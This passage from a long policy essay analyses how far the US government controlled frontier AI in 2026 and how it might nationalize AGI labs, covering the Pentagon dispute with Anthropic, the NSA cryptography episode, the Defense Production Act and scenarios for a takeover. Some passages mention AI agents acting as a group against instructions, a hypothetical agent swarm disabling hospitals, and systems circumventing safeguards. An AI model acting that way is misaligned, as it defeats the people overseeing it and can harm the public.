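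Phillip Torrone, who runs the electronics company Adafruit, compared the episode with the treatment of Manhattan Project scientists who tried to limit the use of the bomb. Amodei presumably knows the precedent, since he often recommends a history of the bomb. The comparison is partly apt, but Szilard had signed away his patent and could only petition, whereas Anthropic owned its models and could refuse. Anthropic lost government business by refusing, but this didn't change what the military could do, because a competitor was available. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to refuse the same uses.

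Under a national security memorandum signed in June, no company may, without approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" AI that the armed forces depend on, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Mulligan's answer still holds when a company decides whether to supply a model, but the memorandum limits what the company can do once the model is in use. The fact sheet also mentions agreements made in May with eight AI companies to put their models on classified military networks.

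### Tests, export limits and talk of shares

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that provides for classified testing of AI models, according to the summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). A voluntary framework based on the order gives the government early access to models, but officials kept the framework's text confidential. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish it (ARI 2026). They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies.

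Also in June, the Department of Commerce made Anthropic cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* says the department feared someone could compromise the models. Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with safeguards against arbitrary decisions. The order came a few months after the president had called Anthropic "radical left".

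On 5 June Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, adding, "It would be a beautiful thing." Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, traces the idea to an odd alliance. Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, had just made a similar proposal, and many of Trump's supporters distrusted the industry. A Sanders bill would give the government half of the ownership. Trump said he had discussed a partnership with the companies, but four people told the Washington Examiner that some leading firms were surprised to hear it (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*).

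### The September accord and the bills in Congress

The administration gave its main public answer to the calls for a slowdown on 29 September, when Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary promise of internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it is "morally binding" and leaves room for later legislation. Zachary Basu of Axios summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

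Amodei welcomed the accord because it recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed, though it did not adopt his proposed speed limits. On 3 December, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by the end of January. The deadlines make the promises easier to check, but the accord gives the government no penalty to impose on companies that miss them.

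In early October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so the choice put a security official in charge of AI.

Congress has considered firmer rules. In early December, the newsletter Transformer counted three major proposals, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator inside the Department of Commerce that could block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises the White House's earlier plan as one with no new regulators, in which federal law replaces state law. Amodei, like the proposals in Congress, would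 let states exceed a federal minimum. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but to pass a law they will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### The code-breaking results

The NSA had been acting out of public view. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI described how each had discovered, while testing unreleased models, that some of the encryption used on the internet has mathematical flaws. They had promptly reported the flaws to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the flaws posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

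*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The original reports relied on unnamed people, so it remains uncertain exactly what the companies were asked to do.

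The reported arrangement resembles the voluntary system that Admiral Inman negotiated with academic cryptographers around 1980, except that this time the researchers went to the agency first. The companies' statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and it did not announce a pause. Companies whose leaders had called for slower AI development that autumn were now arguing against slowing one part of it. The two positions are compatible if finding a weakness early gives defenders time to repair it. But the argument about adversaries applies equally well to the rest of AI research, which Amodei does want to slow.

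### Did the companies bring this on themselves?

David Sacks, a venture investor and former AI adviser to Trump, opposed Sanders's bill but admitted that it appealed even to conservatives. Ma (2026) reports that he blamed the industry's chief executives for its appeal, arguing in effect that companies that keep advertising how frightening their product is should expect the state to take it. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, had already predicted nationalization if Silicon Valley threatened everyone's white-collar job and also refused to help the military.

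Sacks is probably right about public opinion. A voter who hears from an AI chief executive that the technology may destroy jobs has a good reason to want a share of the profits. But his explanation does not fit the government's other interventions. The department threatened Anthropic because it refused terms, and the NSA intervened because of a mathematical result. Executives also warned of extinction in 2023, and this led to no serious move to take shares in their companies. Amodei replies to Sacks that people worry because the risks are real, and that in a democracy the public should respond to honest warnings with concern.

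The other charge is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Sacks made this charge against Amodei's November plan. *Anthropic Armageddon*, in the Washington Examiner, argues that Anthropic can afford staff to comply with complicated rules, while a ten-person start-up cannot. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because Amodei's testing requirement applies only above a threshold of computing power that a ten-person company can rarely afford to reach. Anthropic would still gain if the rules made it harder for a new rival to grow.

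Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a better version of the complaint. He accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition, and argues that a front-runner who proposes slowing the race should not set its speed. He thinks this holds even if Amodei is sincere. Bhabha likewise had good reasons for his small commission and still benefited from it. Some of the motives are also mixed. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who called such warnings "part fundraising" and probably a little ego. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives attribute the warnings to genuine concern.

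The confidential testing framework is a more worrying case of possible capture than any published proposal, because smaller companies cannot object to terms they have not seen.

### Access and evidence

The AI companies have far better access to government than most of the physicists had. Szilard needed Einstein's signature and an economist with friends in the White House, and then waited two months. On 29 September 2026 Amodei met the president together with Elon Musk of SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Trump had banned Amodei's company's products from federal agencies earlier that year. The government deals with these executives because they control something it wants, as the physicists no longer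 did once the Army had their work.

The developers gained about as much from their access to government as Bohr did, who persuaded Roosevelt in conversation but lost his support within a month. The accord included the inspection that Amodei had asked for, but made it voluntary, and left out the slowdown.

AI developers have not needed to offer anything like the MAUD report, because they can show officials a working model. The closest thing to a feasibility estimate is the claim about encryption, which describes a specific result that could be reached with more computing power. It also seems to have prompted the fastest government response. Within months the NSA had issued a public warning, earlier than even the companies expected, and published instructions for replacing vulnerable codes.

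The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident is at least as alarming for anyone worried about losing control of AI, but the government's visible response was much milder. One likely reason is that the cryptographic weaknesses threatened the state's own secrets. Another is that the government had the expertise to assess them. VandeHei argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the staff and technical skill to probe the best models, and its mathematicians could judge the companies' claims. Nobody in government has comparable experience of AI agents that act as a group against instructions. Amodei is well informed, but his forecast of damage within six to twelve months was a worried guess, and he showed no calculation that officials could check.

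### The race with China

Anthropic has argued as strongly as any company that the United States must stay ahead of China. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal article by Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, urged the new administration to tighten export controls on AI chips. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that chips and the tools to make them were the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that a country three years behind in AI might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

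Unlike Germany in 1942, China really is developing the technology, but it is well behind in computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two sites does not give national totals, but the reason for the gap applies across China. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. In its analysis of the contest up to 2028, Anthropic also says the democracies have a "substantial lead in compute".

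The United States leads China by less in models than in chips. The best Chinese models trail the American ones by months, so the race is real, and closer than the data centres suggest. But these figures do not show that China has a state crash programme for AGI, and American analysts have mistaken a rival's potential for its plans before, most clearly over Soviet missiles.

Theft could make the figures for computing power matter less. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal the code-breaking work. The Soviet Union stole much of its early bomb design. If China can copy American results, faster American progress also helps China.

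Critics doubt that the AI race has a finishing line. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the rivalry partly to a belief that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins everything. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, companies have used the race since the mid-2010s to fend off regulation, including a federal data protection law and antitrust reform. Amodei's recent essays fit that pattern less well, because he treats the American lead as a reason why the United States can slow down. In the nuclear cases, fear of a rival almost always made governments go faster. His argument is unusual by comparison, and it weakens each time a Chinese laboratory narrows the gap.

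### Disagreement among the experts

The heads of the AI companies have disagreed less, at least in public, than the physicists did over the hydrogen bomb. Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. The clearest split is over China. Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that Amodei and Huang have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI (models that anyone may download). Both have a commercial interest, since Huang sells chips and Amodei's company competes with free models.

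People also disagree more broadly about who should decide. Karpf does not want companies to set the pace, Amodei trusts neither companies nor the state on their own, and Sacks thinks Amodei's rules would serve Anthropic. With so many views available, an administration that did not want new regulators easily found advice that suited it. It accepted the companies' offer to monitor themselves, much as officials in 1945 accepted the four senior scientists' support for using the bomb and set aside the Franck Report.

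### How much control the government had by December 2026

The table compares the main government actions with what the developers had asked for.

| Date | Government action | Had developers asked for it? | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Commission recommends an AGI programme | No leading company had | None |
| Nov 2025 | Genesis Mission | Not as a way to build AGI | State-run project, for science |
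| Early 2026 | Threat to compel Anthropic, then a blacklist | No | Attempted direction by contract |
| June 2026 | Early access to models and classified tests | Partly; Anthropic wanted compulsory outside testing | Direction by agreement |
| June 2026 | Foreigners lose access to two Anthropic models | No | Direction, by order |
| June 2026 | Talk of government shares | No; it surprised some companies | None so far |
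| Sept 2026 | Accord on controls and audits | Partly; it omitted speed limits | Direction by agreement, voluntary |
| Late 2026 | Reported request to pause cryptography work | No, but they had reported the findings | Direction by request |

The government had therefore reached the second of the four degrees, direction by contract or agreement, but only for some decisions. Private investors still paid for nearly all frontier development. The companies chose what to train, hired the researchers and owned the results, so the government made fewer than half of the important decisions and did not meet the test for running an AGI project. The administration intervened mainly over who could use a finished model and for what, which are the decisions an intelligence agency or an army cares about most.

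In a podcast quoted by Futurism, the technology journalist Kevin Roose worried that the Pentagon dispute was an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalization. That was an overstatement in March, because the department gave up on compelling Anthropic and bought from another company. Events since June fit soft nationalization better. VandeHei reports that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he describes as something "like a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the government can veto some releases without Congress having voted to give it that power, and outsiders cannot tell how often it has used it.

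## How a government could take over AGI development

By December 2026 the US government was directing some decisions about frontier AI, and existing laws would let it go further. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper on the Defense Production Act (DPA), calls it "an overstatement" to say that AI is ungovernable, because laws, executive orders and the Constitution already give officials several tools. The milder tools leave most of the important decisions to companies. Those that would amount to a government-run AGI project are either untested or need a new act of Congress.

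### Contracts, clearances and secrecy

Buying AI is the least disputed way for a government to influence it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts within 180 days. Such terms govern how the military may use a model it has bought, but not what the company trains next or whom else it serves. A company can also refuse them, as Anthropic did. The Pentagon had another supplier but could not switch immediately. According to Lawfare, Hegseth's blacklisting of Anthropic included a six-month transition during which the company would keep serving the military.

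Classified contracts give officials more control. A company that handles classified information needs clearances for itself and for the staff who see it, so the government decides who may do that work and how the company guards it. But the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, which normally excludes a lab's own research. If a lab let classified work spread through its main research group, officials could veto much of its hiring, and its foreign researchers would probably be the first forced out.

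Secrecy orders are weaker because the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers only patent applications, while AI researchers usually put their results online almost at once, as Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) found in *AI Policy Levers*, a review of ten tools that the US government could use to influence AI. They thought it very unlikely that Congress would make AI research secret from birth, as it did with nuclear data in 1946, and noted that many legal experts would consider such a law unconstitutional. They also found it "difficult to imagine" why the government would apply the DPA to AI unless security concerns rose substantially, but five years later Hegseth threatened to use it.

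### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the DPA in 1950, during the Korean War, to ensure that industry supplied the armed forces. President Joe Biden used its information-gathering powers in a 2023 order, since rescinded, that required AI companies to report on their training runs and safety tests. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which contains the powers to compel companies.

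Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the president can make a company fill a government order before anyone else's. Rozenshtein treats this power as well established, and the Pentagon uses it regularly. If computing power ran short, an AI company would have to serve the government first. Fischer and colleagues suggested that the government could also put its own orders for AI chips ahead of other customers' orders. Priority orders could therefore slow a lab's commercial work considerably without changing who owns the lab.

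Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he sets. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War, but has barely used it since. Whether the power would work against an AI company depends on what officials demand.

The government might ask for an existing model without the company's limits on its use. It would argue that this is the same product on different terms, while the company would reply that the limits are part of the product and that nobody can buy the model without them. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause favors the government, though neither side has an easy case.

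A demand to retrain the model to remove its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The regulations let companies reject orders for items they don't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Courts are also sceptical when officials claim vast powers based on vague wording. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge refused to make Apple help investigators unlock an iPhone, but the FBI was relying on a weaker law than the DPA. A company might also argue that forced retraining violates its freedom of speech, a question no court has settled.

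A takeover would go beyond either demand, because the government would need the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and control of the laboratory. The original DPA let the president requisition property, but according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let that power expire in 1953. A president could still try to "allocate" a laboratory to the government, but his lawyers would be relying on a vague clause for a power that Congress once granted separately and then dropped.

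The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that before using Title I, the president must also find that a material is scarce, essential to national defence and unobtainable without serious disruption to the civilian market. Computing power could meet that test, but a finished model fits it poorly because anyone who has the files can copy them.

Officials may not need to win any of these arguments. The DPA carries criminal penalties, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order. Rozenshtein points out that the threat only has to be credible enough to change the company's behaviour.

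The act is also temporary. The stopgap text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law in early September. Congress let the act lapse from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included all the fighting in the Gulf War, and again in autumn 2025. A House committee voted 41–0 in April to extend it to 2031 and to limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. The limit would be modest, since the president declares national emergencies himself.

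A president would also have little trouble calling AI a matter of national defence. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes how the administration used DPA money that October for a gas pipeline to New York, after declaring natural gas capacity critical to defence. Several of the funded projects were in places where Republicans faced close elections, so a government with DPA powers over AI might not use them only for security.

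### The steel mills and the limits of emergency power

In spring 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union called a strike. On 8 April, hours before it was due to start, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents went on running the mills, now on the government's behalf. Truman reported to Congress the next morning, and Congress took no action.

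The Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three on 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's authority had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized this order. Commanding the armed forces did not entitle Truman to seize private property at home to keep production going. The DPA still included the requisition power, but government lawyers had called its procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. Truman returned the mills at once, and the strike went ahead.

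Judges have since relied on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. An order sending officials to run a frontier lab, without a statute authorising it, would fall into one of the two weaker groups. The president would be in a weaker legal position than Truman, because Congress has since let the requisition power expire.

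*Youngstown* does not stop the government from signing contracts, buying shares or issuing licences under a law that Congress has passed. It may also protect an AI company less than it protected the steel companies. Truman held the mills for eight weeks before the Court ruled. Returning a steel mill largely undoes the seizure, but a government that had held an AI model for eight weeks could keep a copy.

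Emergency economic powers are also limited. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a threat from abroad block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. He could use it to cut a lab off from foreign investors or customers, but he would struggle to block its dealings with Americans. The act permits confiscation only after an attack or during hostilities, and only of certain foreign-owned property. The Supreme Court has struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which suggests it would read the law narrowly.

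### Shares, licences and a new law

The US government has taken stakes in 40 companies in a little over a year, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen 2026). The first was in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government bought 9.9 per cent of the company for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised, and became its largest single shareholder. Klaassen calls these stakes bids for control, though the Intel terms give the government no board seat. The government is more likely to gain control by combining its shares with its power to decide which chips Intel may export.

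Taking shares works best on companies that want public money. Taylor-Kale (2026) writes in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground* that Intel was waiting for its grants when it made such a deal, and that its shareholders are now suing over it. She adds that the Pentagon has set up a unit to make deals worth up to $200 billion. The full amount would buy a fifth of a company worth $1 trillion. If a company donated its shares, the government would avoid both the cost and a lawsuit like Intel's. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, cites a CNBC report that White House officials had talked with Sam Altman for over a year about OpenAI donating shares. If the government owned those shares, it would profit from the growth of a company it was supposed to restrain.

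Licensing could give the state more say than a minority stake would. A regulator that approves large training runs, release dates, customers and security plans might well make half of the important decisions, which is the threshold for a government-run project, while the company stays private. But a regulator can usually only refuse what a lab proposes. It cannot make the lab pursue a line of research, and it needs staff who can judge what the lab shows them. Licensing would also need a statute, and the bills that Congress was considering in December would create only part of the system.

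Congress could take over AGI development completely with a law like the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under Jackson's test, the president would then be acting with the greatest possible authority. The main obstacle would be the price, because the Constitution requires "just compensation" for property the government takes. In 1946 the U.S. government already owned the main plants, and Canada paid only about $5 million for Eldorado. But Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and Meta builds its models in-house, so Congress would have to separate laboratories from companies worth more than $1 trillion each.

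Even a law of that kind could not make the researchers stay. Fischer and colleagues note that the DPA provides for a reserve of industry experts who can serve in government during an emergency, but people have to apply to join it. If the researchers who know how to improve a model left, it would fall behind rival models within months.

### The argument for soft nationalization

In 2024 two AI policy researchers drew on obstacles like these to argue that Washington would move towards soft nationalization instead of a new Manhattan Project. Private American companies lead in a technology that will affect the balance of power, and the US government treats military and technological superiority as a top priority, so the researchers expect it to want more control as AI improves. They list thirteen groups of policy levers it could use one at a time, from reporting rules and resident inspectors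 to board seats and government approval of customers. They expect the government to stop adding levers once the combination meets its security needs, and to take ownership only as a last resort.

People who doubt that the US government will take over AGI labs give three reasons. American policymakers believe that private competition produced the country's lead in AI. An industry with more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of workers would resist a takeover in court and in Congress. And the government does not need to own a lab to control how the lab handles weapons, cyberattacks and foreign access.

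One critic replied that this treats AI as a normal technology. The critic argued that if officials came to believe superintelligence would decide the fate of countries, they would get around the legal and economic difficulties and end up with nationalization or something indistinguishable from it. The researchers answered that owning AI is different from controlling it, and that if policymakers took three to five years to become as worried as AI researchers, the government would probably try some of the milder measures in the meantime.

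Another writer thought control could begin informally. Officials could visit a lab, ask to follow its progress, and mention that nobody wanted Congress involved, then take legal control later. The laws on exporting military technology are broad enough that few companies would want to challenge them in court.

Events in 2026 fit both accounts. The government gained influence over the labs without buying or seizing one, and its reported request for a pause in cryptography research was informal. The critic's objection remains open because the government has not yet faced a shock that would test it. The law seems more likely to slow an alarmed government than to stop it, since Congress can remove most of the obstacles by statute.

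### Who has the money

The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 per cent of American gross domestic product (GDP) in its most expensive year. The US economy now produces roughly $32 trillion a year, so the same share today would be

0.004 × $32 trillion = $128 billion.

The next table sets that beside the capital spending that *Fortune* reported in October 2026 for four of the companies building AI data centres.

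| Spender | One year's spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year, scaled to today's economy | $128 billion | 0.4% |
| Amazon, 2026 | about $220 billion | 0.7% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | up to $205 billion | 0.6% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | about $170 billion | 0.5% |
| Meta, 2026 | up to $145 billion | 0.5% |
| All four companies | about $740 billion | 2.3% |

Each of the four companies plans to spend more than the Manhattan Project's cost scaled to today's economy, and together they plan to spend nearly six times as much. The gap is larger if we adjust only for inflation. The project cost $2.2 billion, or about $40 billion in today's money, which the four companies would spend in about three weeks at their planned rate. These comparisons somewhat overstate spending on AI, because the companies' totals include warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and buildings abroad.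 But even if only half of the money went to AI, it would be nearly three times the Manhattan Project's share of the economy.

The US government could raise money on this scale, but it would have to ask Congress for hundreds of billions of dollars every year to duplicate what investors already pay for. In 1942 the physicists accepted government contracts, and then government control, because they needed the state's money, which the frontier labs don't. A takeover would mean displacing rich companies, several of them publicly listed, that employ many foreign researchers and sell to customers around the world. Those customers might not want to depend on a service run by the US government, and losing them would remove much of the revenue that pays for the next model. This makes a sudden takeover unlikely while the companies are doing well.

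### Three ways it could happen

**A serious incident.** Suppose a swarm of AI agents shut down payment systems or hospitals across several states. The government would probably begin by ordering the developer to withdraw the model and appointing a commission. After Three Mile Island, the power companies kept their reactors but accepted more inspection. Similarly, after a first AI accident, the government would most likely require AI companies to have licences. Officials might go further if a second accident convinced them that the developer could not control its systems.

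Advocacy would matter mainly through the proposals developers had made beforehand, because legislators in a hurry use existing bills. Amodei's testing plan is among the most detailed available. The developers' warnings would also make them easier to blame, as evidence that the companies knew the danger. The first signs of a takeover would be government inspectors inside the labs with the power to halt a training run, and an emergency declaration that named AI.

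A takeover could begin with a lab showing officials a model that could disable an enemy's air defences or read its encrypted messages. This scenario is the closest to 1941, when Vannevar Bush took the MAUD Committee's findings on the atomic bomb to Roosevelt. It is also the one in which a few developers could have the most influence, because they would be offering a specific capability to people able to judge it, perhaps in a secret meeting. The government would want the model kept secret and its staff to have security clearances, and might then pay for a version that the company could not sell to anyone else. If the best researchers and most of the computing power moved into that work, the state would be running the leading project even though shareholders still owned the company.

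Flyorov worked out that the Americans had a secret nuclear programme because papers on fission had stopped appearing. Signs of a government takeover of AI might include a lab no longer releasing its strongest models or starting to require American citizenship for its main research jobs. Priority orders for chips under the Defense Production Act would be another sign, if the government disclosed them.

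**A financial rescue.** AI companies are spending far ahead of the income they expect from AI. If investors lost confidence, the government might decide that a failing lab was too important to close or to sell abroad. During the last financial crisis, the US government took about 80 per cent of the insurer AIG in 2008 and about 60 per cent of General Motors in 2009. It also took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, weeks after Congress passed a law allowing it. It sold its shares in AIG and General Motors within about five years, so a rescue need not be permanent.

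A lab's financial failure would remove the largest obstacle to a takeover, because the owners would be asking the state to step in and the shares would be cheap. The advocates would be finance chiefs more than researchers, and they would probably argue that China would win if the lab failed. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in November 2025 that a federal guarantee could help pay for chips, then withdrew the remark, and Altman said the company did not want one. Safety researchers could still influence the terms by urging officials to demand inspections in return for the money, much as the National Institutes of Health attached rules to its grants. The earliest sign of such a takeover would be requests for loan guarantees, followed by long-term government contracts to buy computing power that nobody else wanted.

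The three could overlap. A serious accident might frighten investors and so cause the financial crisis, and a government that had already seen a military use for the lab would be more willing to pay to rescue it.

### How far China could direct its labs

China's government faces fewer legal obstacles. Its courts do not rule against the leadership as the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, and a 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Since 2023, companies have needed a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. State-backed investors also hold small stakes with special rights, such as the 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary that came with a board seat. The government could therefore probably order its leading labs to pool their researchers and work for the state within weeks. It has reasons not to, since private firms such as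 DeepSeek have produced many of the country's best models, and merging them would end the competition between them. The shortage of advanced chips would also limit a merged project, though it means the state could start one simply by moving chips from several firms to a single laboratory.

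## Whether a government-run AGI project would be safer

A government that can take over AGI development, as China's probably can, still has to decide whether doing so would be safer. A state project might be safer than several companies racing under voluntary promises, but more dangerous than the same companies under a strict licensing law. Supporters of a state project usually compare it with the companies as they are now, while critics often compare it with better-regulated companies.

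Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for a state project in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. He is not confident that a government would handle it competently, but he thinks leaving it to start-ups would be worse. The research group Forethought compared one Western project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Its best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, though the group calls the question very unclear.

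### Where the bomb is a poor guide

In February 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. A nuclear weapon does harm directly after one person orders its use, whereas an AI model does harm after a company releases it to the public and people misuse it. Guarding a model the way an army guards its launch codes would therefore not prevent the misuse of models already on sale.

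AI is also easier to steal than nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union stole much of its early bomb design and still needed hundreds of thousands of workers to make the material, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them. AI also already has private owners and paying customers. For that reason Poneman (2024), formerly the second-ranking official in the department that runs the American nuclear laboratories, thinks it is too late for governments to monopolise the technology (*Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*).

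The most important difference between AGI and a nuclear bomb is that AGI could have aims of its own and might act in ways its makers did not intend. Before the first nuclear test, physicists could calculate that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but nobody can yet do a similar calculation for a model much more capable than today's. Coded locks stop people from misusing a weapon, but they would not stop a system that could get around them on its own.

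The historical record is still a fair guide to how officials behave under secrecy and rivalry, because AI does not change that behavior much, but it is a poor guide to theft and to the chance of losing control of the technology.

### Fewer projects at home

Aschenbrenner fears that competition could push every lab to race through the period when AI systems speed up their own development, and that at least one would neglect safety. A country with a lead could use some of it to solve safety problems, but only if its companies slowed down together. Amodei's request for a legal limit on speed is good evidence for this, since he runs one of the leading labs.

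Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on whether a state project is desirable, but she describes a similar advantage in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. A single project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it. By contrast, Anthropic's 2024 safety policy let the company lower its own safeguards if a less cautious competitor was overtaking it.

Fewer projects also mean fewer chances for something to go wrong. Suppose that each of five labs ran an independent 5 per cent risk of losing control of a model. The chance that at least one of them would do so is

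1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23, or 23 per cent.

A single project would then be safer even if it were four times as risky as any one lab. The 5 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the true benefit is probably smaller, because the labs train similar models in similar ways and their risks are therefore not fully independent.

Forethought agrees that a single project would reduce domestic racing, but doubts it would do so by much. Teams within one project can compete, as Los Alamos and Livermore did within the US government's nuclear weapons program. Competing companies also have reasons to examine one another's models and publish safety research, if only to look responsible. A licensing law with common thresholds could probably achieve much of what merging the companies would. Aschenbrenner argues that regulators would be too slow once the situation was changing every week, and he may be right if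 AI development speeds up as much as he expects.

### How a rival would react

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, describes how a rival might respond to such a project. In their scenario, the US government uses the Defense Production Act to send AI chips to a compound in the desert, where top researchers try to build superintelligence and win lasting dominance. China would see the compound by satellite and would act before the US could dictate terms. It could begin by spying, then use insiders to corrupt the training, launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power systems, and as a last resort fire missiles. Burying the data centres could take three to five times as long as building them above ground and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Hendrycks,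 Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare it to nuclear deterrence.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions of people who want to race. If the first country with superintelligence could defeat every other army, and if governments know this, then a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. They see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war:

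- The rival does not understand what is at stake, but then it is not racing and there is no need to race against it.
- The project stays secret, which its use of electricity, chips and researchers makes unlikely.
- The rival thinks it may win, but then the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety.

Spying leads to a similar problem, because the rival keeps pace if it can steal the work and has more reason to attack if it cannot.

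Much of this applies to companies as well. The largest private data centres are just as visible from space, and a superintelligence owned by OpenAI would still worry the Chinese government. Government involvement matters because rivals would take it as a sign of the project's purpose. They can believe that a company wants customers, but they would probably see a national crash programme as a bid for military superiority.

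Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026) judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American project could provoke the race it was meant to win. The bombing of Hiroshima provoked Stalin in the same way. They also note that AI capabilities can't be counted like missiles, which weakens the idea of a stable standoff. A country that cannot tell how close its rival is to superintelligence might attack too early, or not at all. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even from superintelligence. If he is right, a rival has less reason to attack, but the United States also has less reason to race.

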